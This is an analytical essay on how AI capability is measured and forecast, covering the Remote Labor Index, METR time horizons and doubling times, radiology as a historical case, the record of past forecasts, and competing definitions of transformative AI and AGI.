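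The kind of work probably explains much more. Most GDPval tasks call for documents, which language models are good at writing. The Remote Labor Index has many projects in design, architecture, video and audio, where an agent has to operate professional software and notice whether the result looks or sounds right. One project required a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who ordered the whole project would have rejected it, though an expert who saw only the picture might have passed it.

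Neither percentage is the share of jobs that AI can do. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required talking to a client, physical work or a long wait for results, and the final set covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork. Omitting work such as client conversations probably raises the AI's score, while omitting work such as back-end programming, which the evaluators had no easy way to display, probably lowers it. GDPval also supplies a clear brief, so it doesn't test whether a system can work out what a client wants.

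Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. Nearly all the early projects failed, so this agreement is limited evidence that the evaluations were reliable. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

An AI judge would be cheaper than human evaluators but misleading. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it matched the human results for older models. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as people had, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3% for people. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a developer compare versions of a system, but its scores would badly mislead anyone estimating how many clients would pay.

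The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% took about eight months and is far too large to be a fluke, but it is not all due to better models. For the latest tests, the Center for AI Safety let agents use more than 30 professional programs, gave them up to 24 hours per project and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because it costs more to run. A client would care about the result whatever the cause, but these scores don't show how fast the models themselves are improving.

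### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI is now very good at finding software security flaws, but fixing them is still slow. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. When the security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in 2026, it counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed.

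After an AI system reports a flaw, a maintainer has to confirm that it is real, write a repair, check that the repair breaks nothing else and release a new version, which users then have to install. Many maintainers are volunteers with other jobs. If 100 reports arrive a week and the maintainers can deal with 20, the backlog grows by 80 a week, and a system that finds more flaws makes it grow faster. AI can also write the repairs, but METR's study of maintainers suggests that many of them would need more work before anyone accepted them.

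The 4% does not measure the AI's success rate, and it may understate how much maintainers have done. Some reports may have been too recent to act on, some may describe trivial flaws, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling Anthropic. The count does refute a claim that finding thousands of flaws has already made thousands of programs safe. Until the flaws are fixed, an attacker with a similar model might find them too.

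### Radiology

Radiology offers a longer record of what happens after AI does well on one part of a job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

In 2017 a team at Stanford University announced that its system, CheXNet, had outscored the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia on 420 chest X-rays. But the test covered only one disease, and the radiologists had to work without patients' histories or earlier scans, which they would normally consult.

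Good results in one hospital also did not always carry over to another. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained similar systems and found that they did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. In their data, about 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from another. A system could therefore score well on a mixture of the two by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from. The systems could do this almost perfectly, but knowing the hospital doesn't help a doctor there tell which of her patients are ill.

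Meanwhile, demand for radiologists went up. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. She cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Faster reading can also increase demand for scans, because doctors order more when results come back quickly.

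Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. There is now good evidence for the narrower claim in breast screening. In January 2026, *The Lancet* published the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, the software sent the riskiest scans to two readers and the rest to one, which cut readings by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which screening may have missed, were no more common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 in the other group.

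Ten years after Hinton's forecast, AI could take over a large part of the reading in breast screening, but a radiologist still looked at every scan in the trial. Hinton was roughly right that machines would read images well, but he was wrong to treat image reading as the whole job and to assume that the amount of work would stay the same.

This history is weak evidence that other jobs will survive. CheXNet could only label X-rays, while a current language model can also read a patient's history, draft a report and answer a doctor's questions. Those abilities cover more of a radiologist's work and would need their own trials.

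### Which studies support which claims

| Kind of study | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with automatic scoring | The system can meet the scoring rule on tasks like these | Whether anyone would accept the work |
| Blind comparison by experts, such as GDPval | The product is as good as a professional's when the brief is clear | Whether the system could work out the brief or do the rest of the job |
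| Complete projects, such as the Remote Labor Index | The system can finish this share of such projects alone | Projects that need conversation, and how much the system helps a person |
| Survey of users | People believe that the tool helps them | Whether it does |
| Randomised trial with real users | The tool caused the change, for these people and tasks | Other people, other tasks and newer tools |
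| Comparison of firms over time | Firms that adopt the tool produce more, if they are otherwise like the rest | Whether they really are alike, and which use of the tool made the difference |

A delegation record, such as OpenAI's count of how often its agents complete research tasks for its staff, falls between a benchmark and a trial because the work is real but employees choose what to hand over. They are likely to pick tasks they expect the agent to manage, so the success rate would probably fall if they handed over everything.

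The strongest studies also take the longest. The Swedish trial enrolled its participants in 2021 and 2022, so its final results in 2026 describe software that was at least three years old. Chen and Stratton's data ended four months before Fable 5's score on the Remote Labor Index came out. A hospital or firm choosing a tool today can have recent evidence from a benchmark or strong evidence from a trial of an older tool, but rarely both. It can get some of the missing evidence by running a small trial of its own, randomly choosing which tasks get the tool and counting the time spent on review as well as on the work.

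## How far a trend in capability can be extended

A firm can test a tool it might use today, but a hospital planning its staffing for 2030 has to guess what tools will exist by then. Such guesses usually start from what AI systems have already done and extend it to other tasks, later dates or greater scale.

Extending results to other tasks means inferring how a system would do on untested tasks. It assumes that the tested tasks include whatever makes the untested ones hard. Extending a trend to later dates means continuing the line through past scores, which assumes that whatever drove past improvement will continue at the same pace. Extending results to greater scale means predicting what a system would do with more computing power, in training or in use. This assumes that performance keeps rising with computing power beyond the measured range, and that somebody will pay for the extra computing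 power.

Many forecasts combine several assumptions. Someone who predicts that AI will be able to do a month of a programmer's work by 2028 assumes that a trend will continue, that more computing power will sustain it, and that test tasks are a fair sample of a programmer's job. Good evidence for one of these assumptions does not support the others.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often extend the trend in METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes a person three seconds, and one of the hardest, making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster, takes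 eight hours.

To find out how long the tasks take, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they could. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. A later version of the test has 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. But according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

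Each AI agent then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each run as a success or a failure. It fits a curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−β(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t)</sup>)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so β(log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. The 80% horizon is therefore h·2<sup>−1.386/β</sup>.

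METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The first is 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.386/2.45, about 0.57. The table uses this value to fill in the rest of METR's curve. For comparison, it shows a curve of the kind considered in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each further minute of the task, so p = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>.

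| Length of task | GPT-5's success rate on METR's curve | On the half-life curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

The two curves differ most at the extremes. METR's curve puts the 99% horizon at 29 seconds, while the half-life curve puts it at two minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

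METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A time horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of completing every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems also don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them separately.

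### The current horizon and its error bars

METR's estimates became much less precise as models approached the longest tasks in the set.

| Model | Estimated 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 hours 42 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
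| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

One METR researcher wrote in METR (2026) that they had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a range for Opus 4.6 from most of a working day to well over a working week. No task in the old set was longer than 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the set could no longer measure the best models.

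On November 20 METR published results from a new set of tasks, some of them much longer and more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a week means 40 hours and the error is a factor of two in each direction, as it was for earlier models, the true figure could be between 20 and 80 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the rest of the title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

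Measuring AI systems on longer tasks is difficult in large part because people have to be timed on the same tasks. To time four people on one month-long task, METR would have to pay for about 670 hours of work. Twenty such tasks would take over 13,000 hours, more than five times the 2,529 hours used in the original study.

The horizon's estimated doubling time depends on the period measured. Kwa and colleagues found 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) got 196 days in January with a larger task set. For 2025 alone, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated about 135 days. At the latest figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the 207-day rate.

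### When a month-long task would come within reach

Kwa and colleagues chose a month, or 167 working hours, as a milestone because new employees begin to be useful after about that long. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, when Astra came out, the 50% horizon has to double 2.06 times to reach this milestone. If the 80% horizon is one fifth as long, within the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found, it starts at eight hours and has to double 4.38 times to reach it.

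| Assumption about the trend | Month-long task at 50% | Month-long task at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| Doubles every 7 months | November 2027 | April 2029 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 20% less | April 2027 | August 2027 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 20% more | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The shape of the trend hardly affects the 50% dates, because the milestone is only about two doublings away, but it matters a great deal further out. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take a total of 3.6/(1 − 0.8) = 18 months, and the horizon becomes infinite in March 2028. Forecasters who agree on every measurement so far can therefore make completely different predictions for 2028, depending on whether they assume this curve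 or steady doubling.

An error in the starting point matters less than people tend to expect. If Astra's true horizon is 20 hours, every date with steady doubling moves back by one doubling, which is 3.6 or 7 months. The choice of success curve has a similar effect. METR (2026) calculated that reasonable alternatives to its curve would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. At the fast rate, the first change delays the month-long task by about two months, and the second brings it forward by 3.6 months.

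Published date ranges usually leave out some of this uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, calculates its range by resampling the models 10,000 times and does not include any uncertainty about METR's tasks. It extends the trend to tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours. With the starting point used above, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on tasks of that length in May 2028 at the fast rate, and at the end of 2029 at the slow one.

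### Few long tasks, and uneven steps

Critics objected early on that the trend rested on very little data. According to *How to game the METR plot*, progress in 2025 depended on 14 tasks of one to four hours. In the post's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because the model failed every task between two and four hours and those failures lowered the whole curve.

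This is a strong objection to reading much into one model's horizon or a 20% gap between two models, but it is weaker against the doubling time. An unusually hard batch of tasks lowers every model's horizon, which moves the trend line down without changing its slope much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. One untested possibility is that METR may have given the harder tasks to better people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the true doubling time could differ from the estimate.

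Nguyen and Fithian found a subtler problem with the scale. They estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems and compared that with the time it took humans. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute tasks and 30-minute ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the rapid growth around the time of GPT-4, whose horizon was about four minutes, may have come from systems moving through this range. But difficulty rises steadily with length outside the range, and the horizon has kept doubling well beyond 30 minutes, so this effect can't explain recent progress.

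### Whether other work follows the same trend

Unlike most jobs, METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. The people timed for the human baseline were also new to the code. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio holds for longer tasks, a task that takes an outsider a week might take the person who normally does the work two to eight hours.

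Kwa and colleagues replied to the broader objection by scoring the tasks for "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Agents did worse on messy tasks but improved at a similar pace on them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months, on tests of science, competition mathematics and software. But these subjects all have checkable answers. METR's new set of tasks includes work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

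Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises extrapolations of capability by comparing them with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of agents. In OpenAI's data, the 80% horizon for its research tasks is about 12 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives a horizon 33 times as long for the same models. This longer figure was converted from Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than measured by METR.

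Part of the gap may come from requiring an 80% success rate. OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their 50% horizon must therefore be around two hours, about ten times their 80% horizon, while in METR's original study the ratio was four to six. Real requests are more varied than test tasks, and some may be impossible, as Naam discusses. If one request in ten can't be done, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall.

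A gap of this size doesn't necessarily invalidate the forecast. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if performance on real work doubled every 3.6 months, it would lag the benchmarks by about 18 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and adding a fixed delay to the forecast won't correct for it. The record covers only four months at one company, but whether the slower growth continues is the most important thing to watch.

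### Slowing inputs

Trends in capability depend on inputs that cost money, such as computing power. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the horizon's growth depends on computing power, it should eventually slow too. The horizon now doubles about 2.5 times for each doubling in the computing power sold. If that ratio held and the computing power sold took 18 months to double, the horizon would double every 7.2 months, and a month-long task would come within reach in December 2027 instead of April.

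So far, the horizon has grown faster even as growth in chip sales has slowed. One likely reason is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Companies spent little on it at first, so they could increase that spending very quickly, but once it takes up most of the training budget, spending on it can grow only as fast as the budget does. If this explanation is right, the recent doubling time is a poor guide to the next few years.

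Epoch AI estimated in November that the capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and it expects this pace to slow. More capacity lets companies run more agents at once, which helps with work that can be divided up, such as a thousand separate one-hour problems. It helps much less with a single long task in which each step depends on the last.

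AI may make up for slower growth in inputs by speeding up research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from this, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that no clear bottleneck stood in the way of further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. Compounding would require repeated doublings of the pace, each caused by the last, which would give a curve that rises to infinity, whereas a single doubling only makes the trend line steeper. METR has evidence of one doubling at one company, and METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to interpret much of the unpublished data.

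### The argument against anchoring on today's AI

These extrapolations may underestimate what AI will be able to do. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that past trends are a good guide to tasks that AI already does with some competence. But for tasks that it can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, and people tend to assume that future systems will be better versions of current ones.

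Erdil gives several examples of accounts of AI that missed what it would later do. In 2013 Frey and Osborne wrote, in an influential economics paper, that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. Deep learning, in which a network learns from examples, soon proved this wrong. Economists then described AI as a machine for making predictions, just before it began to write text and draw pictures. In 2016 Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which did not mention answering questions, programming or mathematics.

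The same habit affects economic forecasts. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. Erdil reconstructs the figure roughly as follows. Large language models (LLMs) could help with 20% of tasks, and automating 23% of those would be profitable, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 30% of the labour cost on these, and labour is half the total cost, so they become 15% cheaper and productivity on them rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for "LLMs, but better", but it assumes that the list of tasks AI can help with will barely change for a decade.

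Erdil instead starts from the human brain. It performs perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so 10<sup>24</sup> operations should be enough for training. AI companies passed that figure around 2023, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil supposes that the total computing needed to find one lies between the 10<sup>30</sup> operations that people may have spent so far and 10<sup>45</sup>, an upper limit on what evolution could have used, with every power of ten equally likely. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those 15 powers, giving a 20% chance of finding one by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model.

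The brain argument is good evidence that a task is possible, but poor evidence about when AI will do it. The 20% comes almost entirely from spreading the odds evenly over 15 powers of ten, which has little justification. Erdil's criticism of anchoring is stronger than this alternative to it, and has held up well since March 2025. Erdil expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than perception and movement, because evolution had much less time to make people good at it. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit that view.

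The argument still doesn't justify assuming that any particular gap will close. A planner can use it to widen a forecast to allow for abilities that no current test measures, but can't use it to predict dates.

### How past forecasts turned out

People have been wrong in both directions, and often by a lot.

| Made in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research: a computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years late |
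| 2022 | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist: language models will never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table | GPT-4 answered that question correctly in 2023 |
| November 2024 | Terence Tao: the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, will resist AI for at least several years | GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the test's hardest tier in September 2026 |
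| March 2025 | Kwa and colleagues: a 50% horizon of one month in about mid-2029, if the long-run trend continues | Still open, but the horizon had reached about a week by autumn 2026, ahead of that trend |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | About 75% in August 2025 |
| January 2026 | Cotra: a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours within weeks, and about 40 by November |

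OpenAI reported the FrontierMath score in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model. The problems in that tier are harder than the ones Tao had seen, so his forecast was further off than the dates alone indicate.

*AI 2027* may have missed its 85% target for SWE-bench Verified partly because flawed tasks, which OpenAI later found, made that score unattainable. The scenario also predicted an 80% horizon of about four hours by the end of 2025, whereas GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August. But by November 2026 Mowshowitz judged AI's effect on research to be several months ahead of the scenario. A forecast can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another, so claims that *AI 2027* was simply right or wrong are too vague to score.

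Other forecasts have missed in both directions. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt recalled finding "reasonably compelling" arguments that models might have an eight-hour horizon by then. The actual horizon was a little over two hours. A year later, the error was an underestimate. Researchers who measure how well models do without writing out their reasoning had data up to April 2026, and their median forecast was a seven-minute horizon by 2028 and a 30-minute horizon by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes already.

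The misses differ by the kind of forecast. Since 2022, claims that a well-defined test was beyond AI have been proved wrong very quickly. Predictions that AI would soon take over a whole occupation, such as Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists, have tended to come too early. The misses do not show that either optimists or sceptics are generally right, because people mostly remember striking errors.

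### When a trend has earned some trust

A trend deserves trust if numerical forecasts based on it have proved accurate on data that wasn't used to fit it. Cotra's forecast is a good example because she gave a range as well as a median. She put a 20% chance on the time horizon exceeding 40 hours, and it is now about 40 hours. One such result is consistent with a well-calibrated forecast, but it would take a dozen or more to show whether her ranges are too narrow.

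METR's trend has had one fairly clean test. In April 2025 the model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the best models 17 months later should have reached about ten hours. At the four-month rate that METR had reported for the period since 2024, they should have reached about 35 hours. The reported figure is about 40 hours, which is close to the recent rate's prediction and four times the long-run rate's. METR changed the tasks between the two measurements, so the test is imperfect.

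The successful forecast covered a little over four doublings. Going from 40-hour tasks to month-long ones, at a 50% success rate, takes two doublings, so a planner can reasonably prepare for AI to do month-long tasks in 2027 if they are software tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. A year-long task is more than five doublings from 40 hours, which is further than the trend has been tested. Work without checkable results has no comparable record, so a firm would do better to keep its own by writing down each quarter which jobs it expects agents to manage in the next.

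## Which capabilities would justify calling AI transformative or general

A forecast of "transformative" or "general" AI can be scored only if someone has defined what would count. The last of the nine predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, even though it grades its own forecasts every year. LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median date was 2050. Without a definition from Benaich, it's unclear whether the 23-year gap is a disagreement about timing or whether he and the panel are predicting different events.

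Wording alone can shift a forecast by decades. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites expert surveys in which the median date was 2047 for unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the difference in wording probably explains most of the 69-year gap.

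### What a threshold has to specify

Aguilera Briones notes that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort each side gets. A usable threshold has to specify six things. Here they are for the claim that AI can do a translator's job.

| What to fix | A lenient choice | A strict choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Translating a clearly written news article | Everything translators do in a year, including asking clients what they meant |
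| Success rate | One good translation in ten attempts | Clients accept 99 jobs out of 100 |
| Cost | Any | No more than a translator's fee, with checking included |
| Autonomy | A person corrects the draft | Nobody touches the text before the client sees it |
| Comparison group | Adults who studied the language at school | Professionals who specialise in the subject |
| Evidence | Examples that the developer picked | Blind comparisons on jobs that an outsider picked |

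Translation software met all the lenient conditions years ago. LEAP's definition specifies the tasks, the comparison group and the cost, but not the other three conditions. The required success rate alone can determine whether a system qualifies. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, the best ones met most of the requirements but never the full standard for employees.

### Three ways to define transformative AI

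Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends on the AI's effects, so people may be able to apply it only in hindsight. Someone watching a steam engine pump water out of a mine in 1780 could not have known what it would lead to.

Karnofsky therefore added more specific conditions, any one of which would be enough. One is that AI could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. This threshold is much closer to usable, and the systems of late 2026 don't meet it. Much of the world's work is physical, such as farming, building and cooking. Even on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, which need only a computer, AI agents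 still fail far more often than they succeed.

Another of Karnofsky's conditions is that AI could do, unaided, everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition. AI has come closer to meeting this condition, at least in mathematics. But VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), which says that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", also says that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

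Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, in *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (2022), divide transformative AI by the kind of change it could cause. "Narrowly transformative" AI could change one field in a way that is practically irreversible, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI could do the same to most important aspects of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI would cause change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, which is Karnofsky's threshold for calling AI transformative.

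There is a good case that current AI is already narrowly transformative for mathematics. A model that makes progress on 372 open problems in one release has changed which problems are worth a person's time, and it's hard to imagine mathematicians going back to working without such models. The middle level is harder to judge. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that a pervasive rise in productivity would be a sign of it, and the evidence from firms using AI agents doesn't yet show one. But their definitions require only the *potential* for such change, so a lack of visible effects can't refute the claim. Anyone who calls today's AI transformative in this sense is extrapolating and should state what evidence they are extrapolating from.

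A third approach uses economic growth. In a 2020 forecasting report, Ajeya Cotra took transformative AI to mean roughly a tenfold acceleration, from world growth of 2% or 3% a year to 20% or 30%. At 3% the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% it doubles in under three. Current AI clearly falls short of this threshold, since the world economy still grows around 3% a year and most estimates of what today's models could add are a couple of percentage points a year or less. People can use a growth threshold without agreeing on what intelligence is, but it would miss a great deal, including an AI system that transformed the world by helping somebody start a pandemic, because that would shrink the economy.

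### Levels of performance and breadth

AI can be transformative without being general. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Recursive AI" that could do all of AI research and development without human input, and allows that it might arrive before AGI. Such a system would not need every ability of a well-educated adult, such as recognising a tune. Conversely, a system that matched a well-educated adult at everything would be general, but if it cost $10,000 an hour, it would change very little.

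Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems by their performance and the range of tasks they cover. An "Emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "Expert" the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Systems are compared with people who have the relevant skill, so written English is judged against that of fluent, literate adults. A chess program can be superhuman but narrow. To count as general at a given level, a system must perform at that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI in 2023 and said that no system had reached Competent AGI, the level that best fits what most people mean by AGI.

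The scale has no fixed list of tasks, so two people can apply it to the same model and get different levels. GPT-5.5 would be rated Competent based on its 84.9% on GDPval, but not based on its 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index. Superhuman results in mathematics don't settle which level is right, because a model's general level depends on its performance on most tasks, not on its best one.

### A score out of 100

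Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI system that is at least as versatile and proficient in mental tasks as a well-educated adult. They take their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on human intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
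|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in its AGI score, so later AI advances in the subject, including the Navier–Stokes proof, would not raise the mathematics score. This is reasonable for a measure of generality, since a well-educated adult can't prove such theorems. But it means a model could transform a science without increasing its AGI score.

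A high total can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia because it can't store memories, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability. They weight all the abilities equally but acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. With equal weights, the ability that includes reacting quickly and moving a mouse accurately counts as much as mathematics.

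People applying this definition to late-2026 systems disagree most about whether to test the model alone or with its harness, which can let an agent keep notes in files and read them back the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argued in October 2025 that using a very long prompt in place of memory would fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A year later, agents were finishing software tasks that take a person about a week. That weakens the argument, though perhaps not by much, because an agent may need only a few hours for such a task. Including the harness gives a higher memory score. Either choice is defensible, but testers have to state which one they made.

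### Minimal AGI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, sets a lower bar with "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including feats like creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

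Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that generality is hard to measure because tests are easiest to build around one specific skill. No list of tasks can include everything people do. He proposes using a very broad set of tests, then letting people search for any ordinary cognitive task that the machine does worse than humans. If they try hard and find none, he would call the machine AGI.

Under this rule, a single counterexample is enough to reject a claim, so the uneven abilities of current systems count heavily against them. A model that proves theorems but can't pick up the habits of a new workplace over a month, as most employees do, would fail. Legg evidently thinks today's systems fail, because in November 2026 he was still forecasting minimal AGI, with a provisional 65% chance that it would arrive before 2028.

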